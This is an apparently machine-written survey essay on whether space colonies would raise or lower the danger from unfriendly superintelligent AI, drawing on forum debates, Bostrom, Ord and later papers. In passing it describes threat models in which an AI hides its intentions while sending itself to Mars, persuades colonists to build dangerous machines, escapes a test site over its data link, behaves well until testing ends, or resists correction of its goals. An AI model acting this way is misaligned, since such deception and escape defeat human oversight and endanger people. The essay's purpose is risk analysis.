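# Whether space colonies raise or lower the danger from unfriendly artificial intelligence

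## The question and what it depends on

Space colonies are permanent human settlements beyond Earth. None exist yet, but people have argued for decades that a few would make humanity safer, since an asteroid or plague that killed everyone on one planet might spare another. But an AI much more intelligent than people, with goals incompatible with human survival, might not stop at one planet, and a colony full of engineers would be another place where someone could build one. So it is not obvious whether colonies would raise or lower the danger from unfriendly AI, or whether they would make much difference at all.

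People discussed the question most directly in November 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum. A week earlier Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, had talked publicly about sending 80,000 people to Mars, a plan that File 770's *Want To Be A Martian?* described. On 23 November a member writing as Kawoomba started a discussion titled "Musk, Mars and x-risk" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) and remarked in passing that a Mars colony should also somewhat reduce the risk from unfriendly AI. Several people disagreed. One sceptic argued that even an AI built centuries after the settlers had left would catch up with them, and that more settlements make it likelier that someone builds an unfriendly AI, so settling space might raise existential risk. Another commenter objected that the chance of AI depends on how many people work on it, not on how many places they work in. Someone else suggested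 that more settlements mean more people, and therefore more people to build an AI. The sceptic accepted that, but added that scattered populations would also find it much harder to coordinate on safety or to police anyone who pressed ahead regardless. Much of the rest of the thread dealt with other dangers, such as supernovas and climate change, and nobody settled the matter.

### Friendly and unfriendly AI

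"Superintelligence" has a fairly demanding meaning in these arguments. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom used the word for a mind far ahead of the cleverest humans at nearly everything, including social skills and scientific creativity. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. Nor does the scientific community, which can do things that no single scientist can, but isn't integrated enough to count as one mind and can't hold a conversation. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people can already foresee, including self-reproducing interstellar probes. Such probes could reach other planets, so distance alone might not protect a colony.

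An unfriendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival or human interests. It does not have to hate people. GreaterWrong's short wiki entry *unfriendly artificial intelligence* gives the usual example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is indifferent to people. In Bostrom's version, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in setting the machine's goals, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

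The wiki entry's definition is wider than the one above. It covers any artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities, unlike a chess computer) that could do great harm and has goals that make the harm useful to it. The difference has some bearing on colonies, because an AI might be able to kill everyone on Earth, say with an engineered virus, but not to mount an expedition to Mars. A colony could be a decent refuge from an AI like that. It is much harder to argue that a colony would be a refuge from a full superintelligence, and most of the dispute is about that possibility.

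A friendly AI is a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term. According to another wiki entry, LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, it has nothing to do with being personable. The same entry notes that researchers dropped the phrase from around 2015 and now speak of "AI alignment", so newer texts refer to "aligned" and "misaligned" superintelligence instead of friendly and unfriendly AI. Some systems fit neither category, such as an AI too weak to count as a superintelligence, or an "oracle" whose effects depend on how its operators use its answers.

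The word "reliably" matters in that definition because a friendly AI whose goals drifted would protect nobody. Bostrom argued that a friendly AI wouldn't change its goals on purpose. A mind with a single top goal judges every option by how well it serves that goal, including the option of changing the goal. That option nearly always scores badly, since a mind that no longer wants something is less likely to bring it about. A mind that starts out friendly therefore has a reason to stay friendly. The argument covers only deliberate change in a mind with a clearly identified top goal. Bostrom allowed that humans don't have minds of that sort, and it is an open question whether a real AI would. The reasoning also applies equally to the paperclip machine, which would resist any attempt to correct it.

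Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if people survive it.

### Outposts, colonies and other stars

People use "space colony" for settlements that have little in common. An outpost needs supplies from Earth, as a polar research station does from warmer places. If Earth's economy collapses, the people in the outpost will die soon afterwards, perhaps before the last people on Earth do, so an outpost would not help humanity survive the loss of Earth.

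A self-sustaining colony is a settlement that could survive and grow if all contact with Earth ended. The argument that colonies offer protection only makes sense for settlements of this kind. Nobody knows how large such a colony must be. Elon Musk guessed a million people, in an interview reported in the Lowy Institute's *Elon Musk's mission to Mars* (2014). Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019), a blog essay, describes a few thousand survivors in a hardened and self-sufficient bubble. The numbers probably differ partly because they assume different kinds of colony. A few thousand people might survive a disaster in a well-stocked shelter, but making every pump, drug and computer chip from local materials takes a great many specialists. Nobody has shown that either version can work. Even the world economy, with its billions of workers, depends on Earth's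 biosphere for air, water and food.

Self-sufficiency cuts both ways where AI is concerned. A colony that imports its chips from Earth has to keep on good terms with Earth, and Earth could in principle cut off the supply if the colonists started a reckless AI project. A colony that makes its own chips has no such leash. It can mount what one might call an independent effort, an attempt to build advanced AI whose decisions nobody outside controls or coordinates. The quality that turns a settlement into a refuge therefore also helps to turn it into a second place where things can go wrong. (An outpost with enough computers already on site could try too, but it would be working with a stock it cannot replace.)

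An independent civilisation around another star is a different case, mostly because of distance. *Growing Into an Interstellar Civilization* (Ashworth, 2012) sketched how a global civilisation might first become an interplanetary one, and so grow rich enough to reach the stars. The figures below suggest why a civilisation might want the intermediate step. Light delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way.

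| Destination | Distance from Earth | Light delay | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | about 3 days |
| Mars | about 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months |
| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe; 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light |
| Across the galaxy | about 100,000 light years | about 100,000 years | nearly 2 billion years at Voyager's speed; a million years at a tenth of the speed of light |

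The nearest star is about 100,000 times as far away as Mars is at its farthest. No existing spacecraft can reach a tenth of the speed of light, though a superintelligence might well design one that could.

Two features of the table matter for AI. The first is that messages travel much faster than people. Somebody on Earth can send a question to Mars and have the answer within the hour, but an inspector or a soldier needs most of a year to get there, and often has to wait for a launch window that opens only every 26 months. People on Earth could therefore know a good deal about what a Martian laboratory was doing without being able to stop it. An AI, however, is software and can be sent as a signal. If Mars has computers that will receive and run it, it can get there in about twenty minutes instead of months.

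The other feature is how much farther away the stars are than Mars. News from Proxima Centauri takes more than four years to reach Earth, and a reply takes just as long, so nobody on Earth could usefully supervise an AI project there. An attacker from Earth would also need years to arrive, which gives the defenders time, but if it travelled close to the speed of light, they might not learn of the attack until shortly before it arrived. An argument that is sound for a Mars colony can therefore fail for a settlement around another star, and vice versa.

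### Three quantities that come apart

"The danger from unfriendly AI" can mean the chance that anyone, on any world, builds an unfriendly AI within some period, or the chance that all humans die. It can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies, which is the share in each possible outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. These three numbers are equal if everyone lives on one planet and an unfriendly AI would kill everyone there, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing. Once a second world is inhabited, one number can rise while another falls.

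Suppose, using invented numbers, that Earth has a 10% chance of building an unfriendly AI over the next few centuries, and that such an AI kills everybody on the planet where it appears. Now add a self-sustaining Mars colony of a million people, with an independent 2% chance of building one. Suppose also that an unfriendly AI on one planet wipes out the people on the other half the time.

The chance that neither planet builds one is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%, so the chance that somebody does has gone up from 10% to 11.8%. All humans are lost in three cases:

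- Only Earth builds an unfriendly AI, and it reaches Mars: 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 4.9%.
- Only Mars builds one, and it reaches Earth: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.9%.
- Both planets build one: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%.

The chance of extinction is therefore 6.0%, down from 10%, even though the colony makes an unfriendly AI more likely. The expected share of people lost rises, however. Nearly everybody still lives on Earth, so this share is almost exactly the chance that Earth is lost, which is now 10.9% (the original 10% plus 0.9% from an AI that arrives from Mars).

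| | Someone builds an unfriendly AI | All humans lost | Expected share of people lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Earth and Mars, AI crosses half the time | 11.8% | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| Earth and Mars, AI always crosses | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

In the middle row, the colony leaves a person on Earth slightly worse off but the species much better off. Two people could accept every number in the row and still disagree about whether to build the colony, if one cares mainly about the people alive at the time and the other mainly about whether humanity has a future. The result also depends on the colony's population. If half of humanity lived on Mars and the other assumptions stayed the same, the expected share lost would fall to 8.9%, below the figure for Earth alone.

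The bottom row is the sceptic's position from 2012. If an unfriendly AI always reaches the other planet, the three quantities become the same again, and whatever makes such an AI more likely makes extinction more likely by the same amount. The claim that settlement could *raise* existential risk therefore requires both that colonies add to the chance of an unfriendly AI and that distance gives little or no protection from one. The commenter who objected that only the number of people matters disputed only the first premise.

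None of the three is quite the same as existential risk. Suppose colonists on Mars survive because an unfriendly AI has taken the rest of the solar system and Mars isn't worth the effort. Humanity is not extinct, but it may have permanently lost most of its future, which is still an existential catastrophe by the definition above. A colony counts fully as a back-up only if the survivors can go on to rebuild or expand.

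### The positions

The most familiar view is that colonies lower the danger, because a civilisation on several worlds has no single point of failure. Slate Star Codex made that case for catastrophes in general, and Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argued for settling space in reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that reducing one risk at a time would give humanity a long future. Many people who take superintelligence seriously think colonies would change little, because an unfriendly AI would reach them anyway. Others hold that colonies raise the danger, because each separate settlement is another chance for somebody to build an unfriendly AI. The researcher-time view is that the risk depends on the total amount of work that goes into AI, so spreading the same work over more planets adds nothing to it. Some hope for a friendly AI, because the first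 superintelligence might be "unrivalled", in Bostrom's word, and could stop unfriendly ones from arising elsewhere. Others think colonies will come too late to matter, because superintelligence will arrive long before any colony can survive without Earth.

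## The view that colonies lower the danger

The case for colonies as protection begins by assuming that each of n inhabited worlds has a probability p of dying out over some period, independently of the others. The chance that they all die out is then pⁿ. If p is 0.1, humanity has a 10% chance of extinction with one world, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Adding worlds lowers the danger without anyone having to make a particular world safer or even know what the threats are. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, stresses that last advantage. Work on preventing nuclear war helps only against nuclear war, while a distant refuge may help against a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

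This argument depends heavily on the two planets' risks being independent. The chance of losing both Earth and Mars is the chance of losing Earth multiplied by the chance of losing Mars once Earth has gone. If each planet has a 10% chance of being lost, but Earth's loss raises the risk to Mars to 50%, the chance of losing both is 5% instead of 1%. The risks can be linked because the destruction spreads between planets, as a plague or an AI might, or because both planets share a weakness. For example, a laboratory on each planet could copy the same faulty method of setting an AI's goals, and the two could fail years apart for the same reason. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of what off-world settlements would need, lists shared software and command systems among the things that could link a colony's fate to Earth's.

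Even a small shared danger puts a floor under the total. Suppose that one percentage point of the original 10% comes from events that would kill everyone on every world:

| Inhabited worlds | Chance all are lost, no shared danger | Chance all are lost, one point shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The second world is still well worth having, but the third adds little, and even a thousand worlds would not bring the figure below 1%. With AI, the disagreement is mostly about how much of the danger the worlds would share, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks they would share nearly all of it.

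### Why threats might shrink as a species spreads

Astronomers have made a version of the argument that covers much longer periods. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) argues that galaxy-spanning alien civilisations are plausible enough to look for, despite the objection that they would destroy themselves first. It answers that the threats to a species decrease as the species spreads. A single self-sufficient colony protects it from planetary war, climate change and asteroids. Settling a nearby star protects it from interplanetary war and the failure of its own sun. Once it occupies much of the galaxy, even supernovae can't destroy it. Individual colonies can keep dying, as long as the species founds new ones faster.

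This argument is much stronger if survivors can resettle a dead planet. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance of dying out in any century. One planet alone has about a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries. With two planets that never help each other, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 58%. But if survivors always resettle a dead planet before the next century begins, humanity ends only when both planets die in the same century, and its chance of lasting ten centuries is about 90%.

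Wright and colleagues describe a colony as a "lifeboat" whose people can repopulate Earth after any disaster. That works for an asteroid, which leaves behind a damaged but empty planet. But an unfriendly AI might still be on Earth, and then the colonists could not return. They would lose most of the gain from resettlement and have a hostile neighbour as well.

The astronomers considered something close to an unfriendly AI, a fleet of self-replicating machines that sets out to destroy all life in the galaxy. They replied that colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years of extra technical progress before the machines arrived. This assumes that the machines improve little on the way, and it doesn't help Mars, which is too close to gain that time. They added that machines capable of adapting and winning would themselves be a galaxy-spanning civilisation. That is a good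 reason for astronomers to expect to find a civilisation, but it doesn't show that colonies would protect people from the machines.

### Learning from another world's failure

The radio astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, applied the argument to superintelligence. Garrett proposed that AI is a "great filter", a barrier that stops civilisations from arising or lasting and so explains why astronomers have never detected an alien civilisation. Rival groups might arm themselves with AI and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might later kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, because they use up energy and space.

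The astronomical part of the argument uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. With optimistic values for everything else, the number is about 0.01 times the number of years that a civilisation transmits. If AI ends most civilisations within 100 to 200 years, only one or two should be transmitting at once, which fits the fact that we have detected no signals. This isn't strong evidence, because the lack of signals would fit equally well if life were rare.

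It is also unclear what happens to the AI afterwards. A machine that had killed its makers could spread through the galaxy, where astronomers might see it. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to space travel, but suggests that the disaster may destroy the machine civilisation along with the biological one. If so, the AI that acts as the filter perishes early or never gets far from home, and a colony could outlive it. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which spreads through space, would be visible from a long way off and much more dangerous to colonists.

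Garrett thought that if one settled world fell to a misaligned AI, others might survive and "immediately learn" from the failure. Garrett also thought scattered settlements could let people study advanced AI in isolation, without immediately endangering everyone.

Whether a lesson from Earth would reach colonists in time depends on the lesson. News from Earth reaches Mars within minutes, so if colonists only need to know that they should stop their own AI project, they can stop it the same day. Learning to cut the radio link in time is harder, because an AI sent as a signal travels as fast as the news about it and may leave before anyone on Earth notices a problem. A clever AI would also have good reason to keep transmissions from Earth sounding normal. Working out what the builders did wrong, and how to do it right, might take years, with the builders dead and the AI in possession of their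 records.

A colony around another star would get a late warning of an attack from Earth, but the warning may still arrive well before the attacker. If the colony is a distance d from Earth and the attacker travels at speed v, the warning arrives d/v − d/c before the attacker, where c is the speed of light. For a colony at Proxima Centauri, that is about 38 years if the attacker travels at a tenth of the speed of light, about four years at half the speed of light, and only about two weeks at 99% of it. These figures assume that somebody on Earth manages to send the news at the moment the attack sets out.

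The argument that people could learn from an AI disaster is strongest when the disaster is small and contained. An AI that killed a few thousand colonists and then broke down would be a horrible warning, but Earth would have most of the researchers and perhaps years to study what happened. If an AI ruined Earth instead, a small colony would be much less likely to be able to use the lesson.

The suggestion about test sites has a different weakness, which is that researchers have to send their results home, and the AI could escape over the same link. Distance is a decent barrier to a biological virus or a robot, but it does little to stop a program or a persuasive message. A dangerous AI might also behave well until the test was over. If researchers want isolation, an uninhabited station would serve them better than an inhabited colony, so the suggestion supports building remote laboratories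 rather than colonies.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites Garrett's paper as a reason to develop space technology quickly, using self-replicating machines to build industry in space faster. Garrett, however, expects superintelligence to come well before any lasting settlement.

### Colonies that cut themselves off

Rendall's version of the argument doesn't depend on colonies learning anything. Rendall was replying to Thorstad, who argued in *High risk, low reward* that high levels of existential risk make it less valuable to reduce the risk in any one century. If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, its expected future is worth only four times as much as a single century (0.8 divided by 0.2), so surviving the present century doesn't gain it very much. People who believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable must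 therefore also believe that it will soon fall to a very low level. They hope that settling space, among other things, will bring it down.

Thorstad agreed that settlement would protect humanity from natural disasters, but those are a tiny part of existential risk. Ord puts the natural risk at one in ten thousand over the next century and the total at one in six, with much of the total coming from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad found it hard to imagine a superintelligence that controlled all life on Earth and yet was "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He allowed that this was possible, and that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe. But such a civilisation is millennia away, and his opponents' argument depends on a large drop in risk soon.

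Rendall answered that an AI can't transmit itself to a world where nobody is listening. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and some to protect humanity from existential risk. Many of these groups would want to prevent contact with other planets. Some messages would still get through, as even totalitarian states found with foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tricking people into listening. But some colonies might succeed in blocking contact, possibly with the help of their own superintelligences. Others might give up modern technology altogether. Humanity could have a very long future even if only a minority of settlements survived.

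This argument also relies on redundancy, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that colonies give no protection, because they have to show that *every* colony would fail. In the comments under the post, Rendall imagined ten settlements in the solar system. If each had an independent 10% chance of becoming a successful hermit, the chance of at least one success would be 65%, and if each had a 20% chance, it would be 89%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes independence, just as pⁿ does. A superintelligence that worked out how to reach one hermit might well know how to reach them all. Critics also doubted that it would need a hermit to have a receiver, since it could send probes.

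The low-technology hermits are implausible, at least in this solar system, because people on Mars would need modern technology to breathe. A commenter under the post made a similar point, that life on another planet probably requires technology at least as good as today's. Rendall conceded that a colony that had gone back to premodern conditions could not see an attack coming. A colony that guards itself with a superintelligence would have to build one safely, which Earth will have failed to do.

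Colonies that cut off contact to keep an AI out also lose the benefit that Garrett hoped for, since a warning would arrive by the same radio that might bring the AI. Colonists could perhaps compromise by accepting only short plain-text messages, which people would read and no computer would run. That would keep out software, but an AI could still try to persuade the people reading the messages. Each generation would also have to keep following the rule without having seen the danger it guards against.

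Others see the same silence as a threat. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) observes that people who migrated to other stars would have no obligation to stay in contact, and expects their ideas and technology to diverge until conflict becomes likely. It ranks that danger above the astronomical disasters that scattering protects against, because astronomers can predict those disasters but nobody can predict what a civilisation will become. Rendall's post claims only that some hermits might survive, not that they make space settlement a good idea overall.

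### Dependence on Earth

None of this protects anyone if the colony dies when the supply ships stop, and early colonies would be very fragile. Turyshev calculated that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident every year. Making that equipment on site would raise the settlement's average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. A separate pilot plant would cut ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but it would still depend on some imports. Astronauts have printed tools in orbit, but nobody has shown that a settlement could supply all its own seals, electronics, drugs and catalysts, and the lack of a single vital catalyst would be enough to kill a colony. Nobody knows whether people can bear and raise healthy children in Martian gravity, either. Turyshev concluded that nobody can yet put a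 date on full independence.

A commenter on the Oxford post offered a simpler test. Antarctica is far less hostile than Mars, and it has no self-supporting colony either.

Delay reduces the benefit even if the colony eventually works. Turyshev gives an example in which Earth has a 1% chance of losing its population over a century, and a colony would have a 90% chance of surviving that loss. A colony that is independent from the start cuts the chance of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, while one that takes 30 years to become independent cuts it by 0.63 points, because it offers no protection until then.

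*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) argues that settlements could become self-sufficient sooner if people built them with existential risk in mind. That is plausible, since a purely commercial base has no reason to make its own catalysts while it can buy them from Earth. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), the philosopher Gottlieb suggested that colonists could build "reproduction centers" in Martian orbit and spin them to imitate Earth's gravity, though the colony would then have another complicated machine to maintain.

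One of Rendall's commenters argued that a colony could be useful without being fully independent, because it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then get people back to Earth. A large enough store of spare parts might keep it running that long. This is a good reply for disasters that end, but an unfriendly AI may never leave, and then the spare parts would only delay the colony's collapse. The fragility objection is therefore more serious for AI than for most dangers that people build refuges against.

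### Refuges on Earth

A sealed settlement under a mountain would be far cheaper than one on Mars, and closer to help if something went wrong. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, quotes an earlier suggestion by Jason Matheny that building refuges on Earth may be more cost-effective than building them in space. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, say that a good refuge should be able to feed itself, and that people should live in it all the time because nobody knows when the catastrophe will come. Ideally it should have no contact with the Earth's surface, which leaves sites underground, underwater or in space. *Islands as refuges for surviving* counts converted nuclear submarines among the cheapest options. Isolation can also protect whole jurisdictions from disease. The Global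 Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* draws lessons from China and Western Australia, which tried to keep COVID-19 out.

Beckstead was nonetheless sceptical about refuges. A refuge helps only if the catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then aid the recovery in a way that nobody outside could. Most catastrophes fail one of these conditions. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors elsewhere, including submarine crews and some of the hundred or more peoples who live largely without outside contact. Runaway AI is an "overkill" case, at the other extreme, because an AI that powerful could easily destroy anyone in a refuge.

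That changes the comparison of costs. By Turyshev's rule, a colony is worth its extra cost if

V × p × (q − e) > extra cost,

where V is the value of preventing humanity's loss, p the probability of the catastrophe, q the colony's chance of surviving it, and e the chance that the cheaper alternative would prevent the loss. Suppose that the extra cost is a thousandth of V. If the colony would survive 90% of the time and the refuge would work 50% of the time, the colony is worth building when p is above 0.25%. If the colony would survive only 60% of the time, p has to be above 1%. If it is no better than the refuge, it is never worth the extra money, at least as a refuge.

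On Beckstead's argument, e is close to zero for AI. A colony with even a 5% chance of surviving would then be worth its cost if the chance of an AI catastrophe were above 2%. So the low price of bunkers is a strong argument against building colonies as protection from nuclear winter, but a weak one against building them as protection from AI, because bunkers are unlikely to work there. However, whatever makes e small may make q small too, since an AI that could find and destroy every bunker on Earth might easily destroy a colony on Mars.

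Gottlieb thought that distance would make a real difference. Measures on Earth tend to deal with one threat each, while a colony could protect against several, and even if Mars turned out to be a poor refuge, it might help people reach a better one. The Oxford post adds that long voyages act as natural quarantines and that dispersal gives people more time to respond. Its author also suggested in the comments that the closed habitats people develop for Mars would make excellent refuges on Earth. That is probably true, but people could develop such habitats for Earth without going to Mars.

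Colonies have their clearest advantage over bunkers against an AI that can take over one planet but can't yet leave it. People in a well-sealed bunker might survive an engineered virus, but their supplies would be limited, and they would have nowhere safe to go when they ran out because the AI would control the planet. A Mars colony with a working economy of its own would not depend on Earth, and could keep growing and preparing until the AI built a spacecraft.

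## The view that an unfriendly AI would reach the colonies anyway

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Musk at SpaceX's rocket factory. As Hassabis remembered it, Musk explained that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or a general collapse ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list of threats. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work (Isaacson 2023, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*).

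On its own, that remark is no objection to settling Mars, since one more danger on Earth is one more reason to leave. The objection turns up in other accounts of the meeting. Gizmodo, summarising a New York Times report, has Hassabis replying that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. In a Vanity Fair article that Taylor excerpted for a financial magazine, Musk brings up AI himself, as a reason to want a "bolt-hole", and Hassabis answers that AI would simply follow. (Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work* even puts the meeting in 2014.)

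Musk didn't entirely accept the point. According to the Vanity Fair article, he thought that in some scenarios AI wouldn't follow the colonists, and in 2023 he told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". His emphasis has since changed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports him saying that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worries about its safety. A settlement that brings a superintelligence with it would be safe from unfriendly AI only if the one it brings is friendly.

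Ord made the objection more precise in *The Precipice*, in a passage that Rendall quotes. A risk is correlated across worlds if it is more likely to strike the others when it strikes one. Ord thinks that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, but that unaligned AI is "almost completely correlated". He puts vacuum collapse in the same category. This is a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state and the destruction spreads at nearly the speed of light.

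If Ord is right, and a colony would fall in, say, 95% of the cases in which an AI destroys Earth, then the colony removes only a twentieth of the extinction risk from such AIs. That might still be worthwhile. If the original risk were 10%, the colony would reduce it by half a percentage point, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. But the comparison with vacuum collapse is not quite right, because an AI would need a reason to go to Mars, a way of getting there and the means to win when it arrived, whereas a vacuum collapse would reach Mars through physics alone.

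### The warm scarf

Many people who follow AI risk think an unfriendly AI would obviously reach space colonies. Arbital, a website where readers could put a probability on a claim, hosted a debate about whether an off-Earth colony would be about as useful against AI as a warm scarf. Eric Bruylant's estimate was about 80 percentage points away from everyone else's, but the disagreement was about whether a colony could make a friendly AI more likely. Bruylant also thought that being off Earth would give "essentially no protection" from an unfriendly AI.

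Bruylant reasoned that anyone who had paid half a million dollars to go to Mars would be unusual, and that the settlers could design their institutions from scratch. They might therefore do better research than people on Earth and coordinate better on safety. If superintelligence took long enough to arrive, they might well build the first AI able to improve itself. But Bruylant didn't expect it to take that long. He was about 77% confident that colonies were unlikely to be well enough established in time, and about 96% confident that there were much better ways to reduce the risk from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also saw no direct protection in a colony, but he expected colonies to improve institutions over the long term, as he thought European colonisation of North America had done.

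Other participants doubted that Mars would attract the right people. One pointed out that Musk had said he wouldn't go until the trip was very safe. Another suggested that moving the AI safety community to another country would bring most of the same benefits. People willing to risk their savings and their lives to go to Mars may not be especially cautious about AI.

In a companion debate on Arbital about whether a permanent colony would reduce existential risk in general, Nathan Bouscal reported having heard no significant disagreement that a colony would be "useless-ish" against AI. The participants argued about other dangers instead. This is weak evidence, because they had similar backgrounds and mostly stated the conclusion without arguing for it. That conclusion depends on how an AI would travel.

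### By signal

To travel as a signal, an AI needs a transmitter, a receiver pointed the right way, and computers at the other end that will store and run it. It then needs a way to affect the physical world. A colony with normal relations with Earth would provide nearly all of this. A commenter in the 2012 thread noted that an unfriendly AI could send itself to Mars while it was still hiding its intentions.

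An unfriendly AI might not even have to hide to reach the colonies. A million colonists would be unlikely to write all their own software, and would probably buy AI systems from Earth. The program running a Martian air plant might then be a copy of the one that later turned against people on Earth.

A large program takes longer to reach a colony than the light delay alone. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the connections in a human brain at about 100 terabytes of data. Sending that much data takes three months over a link of 100 megabits a second and 22 hours over a link of 10 gigabits a second. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte and would cross the slower link in 22 hours. Colonists could therefore delay an AI's arrival by keeping the link slow, though a patient AI could send itself in pieces.

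An unfriendly AI could reach a colony through messages alone, because persuasion needs hardly any bandwidth. By offering colonists the design for a better reactor or a cure for bone loss, it might persuade them to build a dangerous machine themselves. A colony short of almost everything would find such offers hard to refuse. This approach would fail only with settlers who had decided in advance not to listen.

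Once a hostile program was running, a colony would be easier to destroy than Earth. Even if the program seized every computer on Earth, billions of people would still have air to breathe. On Mars it could shut down the air supply, and it wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do that.

The signal route is much harder between stars. Proxima Centauri is about 100,000 times as far away as Mars, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal would arrive there ten billion times weaker. Equipment that could send 10 gigabits a second to Mars would send roughly one bit a second to Proxima, and the one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years to arrive. A superintelligence could build enormous transmitters to compensate, but the colonists would also need a large antenna and a reason to keep it pointed at Earth. A short persuasive message could still get through.

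### By probe

An AI that sends machines does not need colonists to listen to its messages. The sceptic in the 2012 thread argued that machines could overtake settlers who had left centuries earlier, because machines can survive higher accelerations, reach higher speeds and reproduce faster before sending out the next mission.

Rockets waste most of their energy pushing their own fuel, so Armstrong and Sandberg prefer a fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun. The more acceleration the ship's contents can survive, the shorter the launcher can be. If passengers can stand only normal Earth gravity, the track needed to reach half the speed of light is 0.15 light years long. Electronics in guided artillery shells already survive more than 10,000 times that acceleration, and at 10,000 times the track shrinks to slightly less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is still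 extremely long by present standards, but it would fit inside the solar system.

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and so whether the absence of visible aliens is even stranger than it looks. They weren't writing about an AI attack. They considered what known physics allows and borrowed from nature where they could. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, which is in effect a large, solar-powered factory for acorns. They therefore assumed that a 30-gram machine, including its AI and manipulator arms, could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their cautious upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design. A ship carrying human couples and a factory could do the same job, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes and could not accelerate hard.

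Most of the launch mass goes into stopping, because the probe has to carry its own brakes:

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Launch mass for a 30-gram machine | Energy of motion | Time to Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules | 8.5 years |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules | 5.3 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules | 4.3 years |

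The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so launching either of the slower probes would take roughly as much energy as humanity uses in a year. Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting the energy by dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, use the power to mine material for more collectors, and put these in orbit around the Sun. If each round of processing takes five years, growth is slow at first and then very fast, and Mercury is fully dismantled in 31 years. The resulting swarm of collectors would produce enough energy to launch one of the 15-tonne probes in about 14 millionths of a second, and enough in six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy they can reach at that speed.

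No one has built any of this, and Armstrong and Sandberg single out their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade, and galaxies contain far more dust than the space between them. An attack on a nearby star might therefore have to travel more slowly than the table suggests. But an attack on Mars needs none of this technology, because ordinary rockets already get there in months.

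The same arithmetic shows why settlers would have trouble running away. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brakes from 80% of the speed of light has to start out about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload. A crewed ship of 5,000 tonnes would need a launch mass of more than two billion tonnes. People would probably travel far more slowly, and a faster pursuer that leaves T years later draws level at a distance of

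d = T / (1/u − 1/v)

light years, where u is the settlers' speed and v the pursuer's, both as fractions of the speed of light. If settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and an AI sends probes after them a century later at half the speed of light, the probes draw level 12.5 light years out. Settlers bound for anywhere farther away would find the machines waiting for them. A colony at Proxima, on the other hand, would have had 66 years to get established.

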